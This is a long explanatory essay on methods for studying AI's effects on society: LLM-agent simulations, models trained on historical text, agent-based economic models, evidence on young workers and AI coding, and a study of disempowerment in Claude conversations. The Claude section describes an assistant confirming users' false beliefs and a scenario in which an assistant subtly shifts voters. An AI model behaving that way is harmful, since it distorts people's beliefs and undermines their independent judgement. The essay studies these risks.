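This is a thought experiment, and Zeng and colleagues didn't build the simulation. To test whether imitation matters among the agents, researchers could hide the neighbours' choices in half the runs and compare the curves. The comparison wouldn't show whether people imitate for the same reasons. Zeng and colleagues rate language-model agents as weak for explanation, mixed for prediction and strong for helping groups of people learn through role play.

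Larooij and Törnberg reached a related conclusion in a 2025 review of whether language models solve the problems of agent-based modelling, where researchers were debating validation long before language models existed. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the review warns that language models' opacity may make those problems worse, because researchers can't easily tell a real social phenomenon from an artefact of the training data. When agents follow explicit rules instead, a critic can at least read the assumption that produced a result and change it.

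### Calibration and narrower claims

One remedy is to fit the simulation to human data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a system trained on surveys. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a conventional statistical model. On questions kept out of training, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real results, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for using the national figure.

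The gains are real but modest, and the questions came from survey families represented in the system's training data. On new questions, the system's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for two models that run on a provider's servers. Calibration can also go out of date. Wu and colleagues note that Bisbee and colleagues got different distributions of answers from the same ChatGPT prompt at different times.

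Another remedy is to claim less. When agents vary too little but get the average right, Wu and colleagues recommend reporting only broad patterns in the group, treating exact percentages with caution, and not reading meaning into any one agent's decisions. Of the 21 leading papers in their review, 18 already made only qualitative claims about groups. But in the strike example, too little variety changes even the broad pattern, from everyone striking to no one striking, so a cautious claim can still be wrong if nobody has checked that the agents vary enough for the question.

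### Models trained only on the past

A more ambitious remedy is to train a language model only on text written before a certain date, then test it on what happened next. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several such models. Ranke-4B has versions with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1913. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers can test financial forecasts using a model whose training text doesn't include the outcome.

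The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on old text as simulated people, because a model trained on text up to 1930 can't recognise an experiment that psychologists devised in 1950. Researchers could also use these models to test forecasting methods. In an August 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a plan to train a model on text up to 1930 and measure how much probability it assigned to real newspaper headlines from 1940. Researchers would improve the prompts and procedures around the model until its forecasts got better, then apply the same procedures to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask it about 2035. Duvenaud and two colleagues have since released Talkie, a model trained on text up to 1930, but nobody has yet shown that this approach forecasts past decades well.

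A model with a historical cutoff must not have learned from later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes that giving a modern model extra training on old texts doesn't meet this requirement, because the model still contains what it learned before. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. Wrong answers are evidence against a leak only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since a model that knows little history would get those questions wrong anyway.

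Other limits are harder to remove. These models are small by current standards, partly because far less old text exists, so a failed forecast may reflect a weak model rather than a bad method. Old books and newspapers also represent the views of the people who wrote them better than those of factory workers. Regular national opinion polls began only in the 1930s, so researchers have little to compare simulated opinions with for earlier decades. Once they have adjusted their procedure to fit the 1940s, they need to test it on a different decade.

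### Behaviour in a society transformed by AI

None of these remedies covers how people would behave in a society where AI does most of the work, because no human data from such a society exist. Calibration makes agents resemble people whose employers and governments still need them. Li and Tao warn that agents trained on human data may generalise poorly to conditions unlike those in the data, which are the conditions researchers most want to simulate.

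Historical models come closest, since researchers can at least check whether a method anticipates how people respond to a large change. They could ask a model trained on text up to 1913 about the spread of cars or the mass unemployment of the 1930s. Accurate answers would be a good reason to trust the method more. But throughout the twentieth century, states still needed most of their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when that stops, and researchers can't check the method against such a change because no whole industrial society has gone through one since 1913.

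Researchers can test some of the simulated responses separately. People have lost jobs to machines and lived on income they didn't earn by working, and simulated people should reproduce what is known about how people responded to each. These tests would not show how the responses combine when nearly everyone is in the same position. For example, a worker who loses her job today may vote differently afterward, but she lives among people who still have jobs.

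If the simulated residents of the factory town quietly accepted their loss of influence, the models' trained agreeableness might explain it. The result would be harder to dismiss if they organised and resisted despite that training, without a prompt that hinted at resistance.

Duvenaud is pleased that researchers are building small simulated economies and hopes these simulations will help show what makes political systems stable, though he also calls them "very ridiculously oversimplified". For now, their most defensible use is to explore assumptions. Researchers could set the workers' willingness to strike at several levels and see at which level the town's government starts to neglect its residents. But when researchers set that willingness themselves, the language model contributes little to the answer, and a few explicit rules would need less computing power and be easier to check.

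## What economists learned from agent-based models

Economists were simulating economies long before language models could make a firm's decisions. In an agent-based model, they give each household, firm or bank its own explicit rules, let these agents interact, and observe what happens to the economy as a whole. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) presents the method as a way to relax the usual assumptions of economic models. Many economists have been sceptical, and most of their objections also apply to simulations of AI's effects on society.

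### How the models work

Suppose ten bakers sell identical loaves. At a price of $p$ dollars, customers want $120 - 20p$ loaves a day and the bakers bake $40 + 20p$. In an equilibrium model, economists solve for the price at which the two amounts match, which is \$2. In an agent-based model, they give each baker a rule. Axtell and Farmer give the example of lowering prices by 5% if stocks exceed a target, and a baker could also raise prices by 5% after selling out. If bread starts at \$3, the bakers have 40 stale loaves on the first evening and cut the price to \$2.85. After eight cuts the price is \$1.99 and they sell out. It then stays within ten cents of \$2.

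The two methods nearly agree here, but the agent-based model also shows how the bakers reached \$2. Suppose two of them go bankrupt during the days of losses and lay off their staff, who then buy less bread. Supply and demand both fall, so the price may settle somewhere else. An economist who solved only the two original equations would miss this.

Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms make the best decisions they can given their expectations. They typically also understand how the economy works, so only random shocks surprise them. The agents in an agent-based model instead follow rules of thumb and forecast from limited information.

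### Traders who bid at random

Some market outcomes require very little intelligence from the agents. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that chose bids and asking prices at random. The only restriction was that buyers never bid more than a good was worth to them and sellers never asked less than it cost them. The traders still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

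*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example that helps explain this. Buyers value five units of a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is greatest when only three units are sold and the three lowest-cost units go to the buyers with the three highest valuations, which yields $(10 + 8 + 6) - (5 + 3 + 1) = 15$. If all five are sold, the gain is only $30 - 25 = 5$, regardless of who trades with whom. An efficient market therefore has to keep the buyers with the lowest valuations and the sellers with the highest costs from trading.

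The auction itself produces much of this efficiency. A buyer who values the good at 2 can only trade with the seller whose cost is 1, while a buyer who values it at 10 can trade with any seller. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count at any moment, so the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first. Once they have left, no remaining buyer and seller can trade without a loss. When Gode and Sunder let the programs trade at a loss, prices fluctuated widely and efficiency was low.

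Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. An auctioneer has good reason to stop people from bidding money they don't have, but no reason to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, and no way to know when they do. The restriction against bidding above that value therefore describes the traders' own good sense rather than a rule of the market. They also find that prices never settle down when traders bid at random. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that learned from earlier bids which offers others would accept.

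So the same simple agents can get one aggregate outcome right and another badly wrong. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that its results also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction's rules. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that cleverer traders don't necessarily help.

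Researchers who simulate a market of AI agents could also run it with random bidders. If the market were just as efficient, they would have no reason to attribute its efficiency to the AI agents' intelligence.

### Too many rules that fit

Economists who assume that people make optimal decisions have relatively few choices about how to model behaviour. Without that assumption, they can choose from countless rules, a problem that the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality". *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) reports the related criticism that agent-based models have so many parameters that economists can make them match almost any pattern in the data. Laboratory experiments can narrow the choice of rules, and *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* (Steinbacher, Raddant and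 colleagues, 2021) describes how such experiments have improved the modelling of agents.

Even a perfect match can leave the cause unknown. Suppose the share of firms that use AI in year $t$ follows the S-shaped curve

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

where $t_0$ is the year in which half the firms use it and $k$ sets the speed. One economist thinks firms copy one another, so that adoption grows in proportion to both the share of firms that use AI and the share that don't: $dF/dt = kF(1-F)$. This produces exactly the curve above. Another economist thinks firms ignore one another. In this second model, each firm has a maximum price that it will pay for an AI system, and the price falls by the same amount every year. If these maximum prices follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the logistic), the second model produces exactly the same curve.

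A tax that stopped the price from falling would end adoption in the second model but make no difference in the first. No amount of data on total adoption could show which economist was right. The economists would need other evidence, such as whether firms tend to adopt AI soon after their competitors do.

Critics also complain that results are hard to trace to causes. In Poledna and colleagues' model, for example, when one firm goes bankrupt, its suppliers and workers can lose income. The bank writes off the firm's debt and may have to lend less to other firms, some of which then fail too. To find out which link caused a recession, researchers would have to switch off the links one at a time and rerun the model each time. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) adds that the method's formal precision, an advantage in less mathematical fields,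 was nothing new to economists.

Advocates of agent-based models reply that equilibrium models have a worse fault. In *Nature* in 2009, Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley argued that equilibrium models rule out, by assumption, the kind of financial crisis that had just happened. The complaint was fair then, but economists have since added financial markets, learning and differences between households to these models. Poledna and colleagues cite research in which adding financial markets improved forecasts during financial distress but did less well in calm periods. Axtell and Farmer now see the two approaches mainly as complements, and want evidence to decide between them where they compete.

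### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas raised an objection that matters for any model used to compare policies. He considered models of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

in which the next state of the economy, $y_{t+1}$, depends on its present state, on policy $x_t$, on random shocks $\varepsilon_t$, and on coefficients $\theta$ that economists have estimated from past data. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists would change $x$ and leave $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ partly reflects people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. If $\lambda$ describes the rule by which the government sets policy, the coefficients are really $\theta(\lambda)$. A new rule changes them, so estimates made under the old rule are not a reliable guide to the new one.

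For example, people whose pay rises have always been permanent might spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. A government that used this figure to predict spending from a one-off tax rebate would probably overestimate it, because people who know the money won't come again will save more of it. Many economists responded to Lucas by deriving behaviour from people's preferences and firms' technology, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed.

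Agent-based models only partly escape the critique. The relationships between aggregates can change with policy because they arise from the agents' interactions, but the agents' rules contain fixed coefficients. In Poledna and colleagues' simulation of the Austrian economy, households spend about 94% of their expected disposable income. They would therefore spend roughly €940 of a one-off €1,000 rebate, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall. The agents update their forecasts of growth and inflation every quarter, but only from past data, so they would not react to a tax announced two years in advance until it began to affect the economy.

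Language-model agents could read the announcement and change their plans immediately. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEconomist*, argue that this flexibility lets the agents simulate responses to new policies, such as a universal basic income, that are hard to capture in fixed rules. But the agents may not respond as people do. Those in the simulated town in Pokhara spent only 3 to 4% of their windfall, which is below the human range.

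If the agents represent AI systems rather than people, the critique applies to their owners. A company may rewrite its purchasing agent's instructions when competition law changes. An experiment with the old instructions would then be a poor guide to the effect of the new law.

### Forecasts of the Austrian economy

For years, economists mainly tested agent-based models by checking whether they reproduced familiar patterns, such as booms and busts, or a few huge firms among many small ones. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) reviews stricter procedures. In one, researchers keep only the parameter settings that reproduce several known patterns, then study what the remaining versions of the model have in common. This is more honest than picking one version when several fit, but the patterns are still ones the researchers knew beforehand.

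Poledna and colleagues instead tried to predict data they had not used for fitting. Their model has one agent for each of Austria's nearly nine million people and one for each business. They took most parameters directly from official statistics or calculated them from the national accounts, which left much less room to adjust the model until it fitted. A few numbers are still rough assumptions, such as setting the number of government bodies at a quarter of the number of domestic firms.

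Each simulated quarter begins with forecasts of growth and inflation, which firms use to set prices and production. Firms then take turns, in random order, seeking loans and hiring workers. After production, customers choose sellers partly at random, but are more likely to pick firms that are large or charge low prices. Finally, the program updates everyone's accounts. Poledna and colleagues started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and used the average as the forecast.

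They compared these forecasts with those of four other models. An autoregression predicts the next quarter's growth from the last quarter's. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses recent values of several variables, such as exports and interest rates. A vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships between those variables. The fourth was a standard DSGE model. The table shows the typical error in GDP forecasts, in approximate percent, partly calculated from the relative errors they report.

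| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| VAR | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| DSGE | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model and the autoregression both had about half the VAR's error, even though the autoregression has no agents and hardly any parameters. The VECM, another purely statistical model, had the smallest errors at every horizon in the table. Ten years of data are too few to show reliably which model forecasts best, and even halving the VAR's error wasn't a statistically significant improvement. In an earlier working paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) had claimed that the agent-based model significantly outperformed the standard ones in the long run. The published abstract claims only that it can compete with them.

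Many economists had thought agent-based models could not forecast, so matching the standard models was still an achievement. Unlike the autoregression, the agent-based model also gives forecasts for individual industries that add up consistently. The quality of these forecasts varies. For real estate, the model's error three years ahead was 3.7 times that of a VAR, which Poledna and colleagues attribute to how national accounts estimate rents.

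The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because it used revised data. Some of the Austrian tables it relied on are published four or five years late, so a forecaster in 2010 would not have had them. The test also couldn't show whether agent-based models predict crises better, which is the main argument their advocates make, because it covered only years between the financial crash and the pandemic.

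Poledna and colleagues also gave the model the actual later figures for exports, imports and government spending, which it does not explain. Its forecast error three years ahead fell from about 3.0% to 1.3%, so more than half of the error had come from not knowing those figures.

### Housing models at central banks

Central banks have used agent-based models mostly alongside their standard ones, and housing is the best-known case. In 2016, the Bank of England published a model of the UK housing market with first-time buyers, owner-occupiers, renters and landlords. In simulations, capping the share of new mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income dampened the cycle in house prices, and having more landlords tended to strengthen it.

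Housing suits agent-based models because a policy such as a mortgage cap affects some households and not others, so a model with one average household would miss much of its effect. Surveys and mortgage records also show what individual buyers do, and economists can compare the simulated cycles with several real ones. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) has since added housing markets to the Austrian model. But the DSGE model remains the standard for forecasting, as Poledna and colleagues acknowledge, and results like theirs are unlikely to displace it.

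### When the economy has no precedent

The Austrian study is a good example for anyone simulating an AI economy. Its forecasts were tested on data not used to fit the model, its benchmarks included a very simple rule, and its replication code is documented. The problem of multiple fits suggests also reporting how the results change with the parameters. Some of these steps are impossible when the simulated economy is unlike any that has existed.

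As in the wage example, there are no data yet to check the forecasts against. Accurate forecasts of nearer outcomes, such as the share of firms that will use AI agents next year, would be only weak evidence that forecasts for an economy run mostly by AI are right.

Comparing a model's accuracy with that of a simple rule fails for the same reason, and it can mislead until the outcome is known. Suppose human influence over government stays constant until 2035 and then falls quickly. A rule that always predicts no change would be right every year until then, and it would beat a model that correctly predicted the decline but dated its start a few years too early. Replacing the agents with random or rule-following ones still works as a comparison because it requires no data from the future.

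Poledna and colleagues could count Austria's firms and workers, but there is no census of companies run by AI. Researchers modeling those companies have to guess more of the parameters, so they have more reason to try other values. With ten uncertain parameters and three values for each, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Running them all may be feasible when agents follow simple rules, but Regmi and colleagues' study of Pokhara, which is large for a language-model economy, had 91 usable runs. Researchers can sample the combinations instead, or use simple rules to find the parameters that matter and then vary only those in runs with language models. Neither approach would reveal a mechanism that everyone had left out of the model.

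Researchers can publish their code without a precedent. But to rerun a simulation with language-model agents, others also need access to the same model, which its provider may change or withdraw. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem.

### Language-model economies in 2026

Regmi and colleagues apply several of these lessons. They chose their conditions, hypotheses and rules for excluding runs in advance. They followed the rules strictly, dropping one run because 56 tourists had arrived and the minimum was 56.5. They also recalculated the main results from the raw records with a second program in a different programming language, and required each agent's change in wealth to equal the sum of its transactions. Poledna and colleagues impose similar bookkeeping on their model, so that every payment leaves one account and enters another.

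These checks verify the bookkeeping, not the town's resemblance to a real economy. Regmi and colleagues have released the records of their runs but not the platform, so others can reanalyse the results but can't rerun the town with different parameters to test how sensitive the results are to them.

AgentEconomist, built by Chen and colleagues, helps economists turn a hunch into a simulated experiment. The system searches more than 13,000 economics papers, proposes a hypothesis, sets up groups to compare, and runs them in an economy of language-model households and firms. Fifteen people with backgrounds in economics or related fields rated its hypotheses above those of general-purpose chatbots, with an average of 4.50 out of 5 for grounding in the literature, compared with 3.11. These ratings concern the quality of the ideas, and Chen and colleagues say they did not assess the system on empirical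 data analysis.

In Chen and colleagues' case study, government support for innovation raised households' income by 27.9% and their consumption by 4.3%. Chen and colleagues call this directionally consistent with established economic mechanisms. But agreement with the literature is weak support here, because the hypothesis came from the literature and the language models were probably trained on much of it. The PIMMUR audit found a similar problem when models identified the experiments they were in.

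If the simulated households started out spending no more than they earned, and the spending and income figures cover the same period, they spent at most about 15 cents of each extra dollar ($4.3/27.9$). That is low even for a windfall, and people would normally spend more of a lasting rise in income. AgentEconomist's code is public, so other researchers can look for the cause. They could make households spend a fixed share of extra income, try 4%, 30% and 94% in turn, and see which of the simulated policy effects remain.

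## Inferring AI's effects on society from observational data

Researchers can also study the real economy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, payroll firms, software platforms and AI companies have collected records on millions of people who use AI or compete with it. These people are part of the system being studied, so nobody has to show that they behave like real people. But researchers still have to show which changes in the records AI caused.

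### Causal effects and comparison groups

The causal effect of AI on a firm is the outcome with AI minus the outcome the firm would have had without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers estimate the missing outcome from other firms. In a randomised trial, chance decides which firms get AI, so the two groups should do about equally well without AI. Outside a trial, firms choose for themselves, and the ones that adopt AI may have been growing faster already. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, which gives the right answer if both groups would have changed equally without AI. When researchers don't know who uses AI, they often use an exposure measure, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, to compare highly exposed occupations with less exposed ones.

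These methods usually assume that one firm's adoption of AI doesn't affect other firms' outcomes. Researchers call such effects interference, and they are normal among competitors.

Suppose 100 firms each sell $100 of goods a day. Half of them adopt AI and their sales rise by 10%, to $110. The other half lose customers to them and their sales fall by 5%, to $95. The difference-in-differences estimate is 10 - (-5) = 15 percentage points, but average sales rise by only 2.5%.

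We can't infer from either number what happens when every firm adopts AI. Half of each adopter's extra $10 came from a non-adopter, and that source disappears once every firm has adopted. If the other $5 came from people who had never bought such goods before, universal adoption might raise sales by 5%. If it came from foreign firms that are about to adopt AI too, the gain might eventually be zero. The gain could also exceed 10% if AI tools improve as more firms use them. The figures from a market where only half the firms have adopted would be the same in all three cases.

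Let $Y(z, s)$ be a firm's average sales when a share $s$ of firms use AI, where $z$ is 1 if the firm itself uses it and 0 if not. Comparing adopters with non-adopters when half of firms use AI gives $Y(1, \tfrac{1}{2}) - Y(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$. The effect of universal adoption is $Y(1, 1) - Y(0, 0)$, and nobody can observe $Y(1, 1)$ until every firm uses AI.

Randomising which firms get AI would not solve this, since firms without it would still lose customers to those with it. Researchers could randomise whole markets instead. With 30 isolated towns, they might give AI to no firms in ten towns, half the firms in another ten and every firm in the rest, then compare total sales. This could work for local delivery services but not for a national economy, where firms trade with one another and buy AI from the same few suppliers.

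### The dispute over young workers

Economists have argued most about AI's effect on people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

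Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a descriptive fact rather than an estimate of AI's effect. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives the resulting gaps in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
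| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and economists who doubt the AI explanation, such as Iscenko and Millet (2026), have pointed to them. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, although the available measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear why. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so education may be part of how AI causes the gap, and adjusting for it would then remove some of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

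The two groups of occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so part of the fall reversed that earlier gain. The size of the gap may also be specific to the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data and 2 in a large government survey. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services but not for education, health and public administration.

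In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Remote work makes it harder for managers to supervise beginners and for beginners to learn from colleagues, so beginners become a worse investment. The jobs that can be done from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77.

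Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they modelled AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure predicted a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, and the same increase in remote-work exposure predicted a fall of 1.69. When they included both in one model, the predicted fall shrank to 0.41 for AI but only to 1.42 for remote work. Junior hiring also later fell by about a point more at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 than at similarly exposed firms that had not.

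Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the data sets explain the difference. In Lambert and Schindler's records, which come largely from LinkedIn profiles, "junior" refers to the job, whereas the payroll data identify young workers by age.

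Other evidence is mixed. David Deming stresses in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT, though Lambert and Schindler date the decline to late 2022. Employ America notes that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, by which time recent graduates had been doing worse than other workers for years. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, even among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI.

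### What would separate the explanations

The cause matters for policy. If remote work is the cause, employers can reorganise training and mentoring. Lambert and Schindler think an AI effect might require more drastic measures, such as wage subsidies.

The most informative occupations are those where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Family therapists and lawyers can work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but have to be present. There are few such occupations, and they differ from the rest in other ways. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) uses variation across college subjects instead, rating each subject by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates used to take. Students chose their subjects before AI spread, so the rating can't reflect people leaving exposed jobs. It can still reflect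 remote work, since the same subjects lead to AI-exposed jobs and to remote ones.

Later data should make it easier to tell whether AI or remote work caused the decline in junior hiring. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the gap widened from 15% to 19%. AI improved a great deal in that time, and the shift to remote work was long over. This somewhat favours AI as the explanation, unless firms are still slowly adapting to remote work. A sharper test would follow firms that ordered staff back to the office, because their junior hiring should recover if remote work caused the decline.

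Both camps want data on which firms actually use AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study with such data, covering more than 21,000 US firms. At those that spent the most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This growth may not be good news for young workers, because it has the same weakness as the 15% in the example. Thriving firms may buy more AI, and adopters may have grown at the expense of competitors that then hired fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite evidence that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI, so the effects of remote work and AI may be hard to separate within firms.

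Even if researchers established that AI caused the whole gap, they still wouldn't know how many jobs young people had lost because of it. Of every 100 young workers in the payroll sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 in the exposed occupations and 47 in the others, or 98 in total. If four of the 47 would have been in exposed occupations without AI, the numbers without AI would have been 55 and 43, which also add up to 98. AI would then have caused most of the 19% gap without reducing young people's total employment. The gap can also understate job losses. If people who lost office work spent less in restaurants, employment would fall in both groups, and the gap between them would not capture the full decline.

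### More code but little more software

Software developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records, so they are a good group for studying how individual gains translate into output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Unrecorded AI use was less common then, so it distorts the comparison less, but the method compares activity from different years.

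With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180% more commits (recorded sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases in projects and releases to work that people still do, such as reviewing the code.

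They model each stage as a combination of the output of the stage before, $X$, and human effort, $H$, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with equal weights and a single stage, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and AI raises $X$ to 2.8, a 180% increase, $Y$ rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise $Y$ by no more than 26%, because the reviewers' time hasn't changed.

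So the fall from 180% to 30% happens within each developer's own work, before any competition between developers. Developers compete once their software reaches users, who have limited time. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. App-store totals include the effects of interference, since a download that one app takes from another leaves the total unchanged. But there is no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much use new apps would have attracted without AI.

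The size of the individual gain is uncertain too. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29% of US Python functions but has increased online code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% estimate is for current levels of use, not for a developer who adopts every tool, which may account for much of the difference. Demirer and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, though other agent studies found gains of 35 to 40%.

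A developer can multiply her own output with AI and see no change in the market, so AI's ability on single tasks may be a poor basis for forecasting a rapid loss of human participation. The need for human review limits output, but it also keeps people necessary. How long this lasts depends on whether AI learns to do the reviewing.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Jobs and software are at most indirect evidence about human influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment itself, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

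They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. They mostly measured the potential for each of these, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for false beliefs is severe if the AI confirms a user's belief in a government plot against him. The potential for actions that go against a user's values is severe if he hands over decisions in many areas of life.

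Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. About 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Another measure, at 0.018%, was signs that a user had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it.

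Rates this low are sensitive to small errors by the classifier. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would alone produce about 750. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't rated severe. The classifier may also miss cases, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it.

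The trend over time comes from a different sample, conversations on which users chose to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the kind of people who give feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. That is worrying if developers train models on such ratings, and it resembles the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe, under which people willingly choose each step.

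It is much less clear that these rates are evidence about society's loss of influence. Suppose a company replaces its accountants with AI agents. The accountants lose their income and bargaining power even if none of them ever had a misleading conversation with a chatbot, and the agents do their work without talking to the public. Software development makes up about 40% of the conversations and has some of the lowest rates, yet it is among the occupations where AI has taken over the most work. The rates could therefore be lowest where people are losing their economic role fastest.

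Sharma and colleagues recognise the difference and describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. They suggest that competition could link the two. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if people in those teams defer to the AI, a growing share of important work will reflect values that aren't their own. To test this, researchers would need to know which teams win contracts or elections, and transcripts don't contain that information.

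Conversation ratings also miss small influences that all push in the same direction. If an assistant moved ten million voters by one point on a 100-point scale of support for some policy, every conversation might correctly be rated "none", but the combined shift could change the result of a close vote. A thousand severe cases that pull people in unrelated directions might not change the result. To measure society-level influence, researchers would have to compare the direction of the effect across users, ideally by randomly varying the assistant's behaviour between whole regions.

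### Indices of human influence

One could instead track society directly with an index. It could include labour's and consumer spending's shares of GDP, both of which Kulveit and colleagues cite. It could also include the share of taxes that comes from wages and the share of some kind of work that people still do, such as the 71% of Python functions that AI apparently doesn't write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already publish monthly indicators of employment by age and AI exposure.

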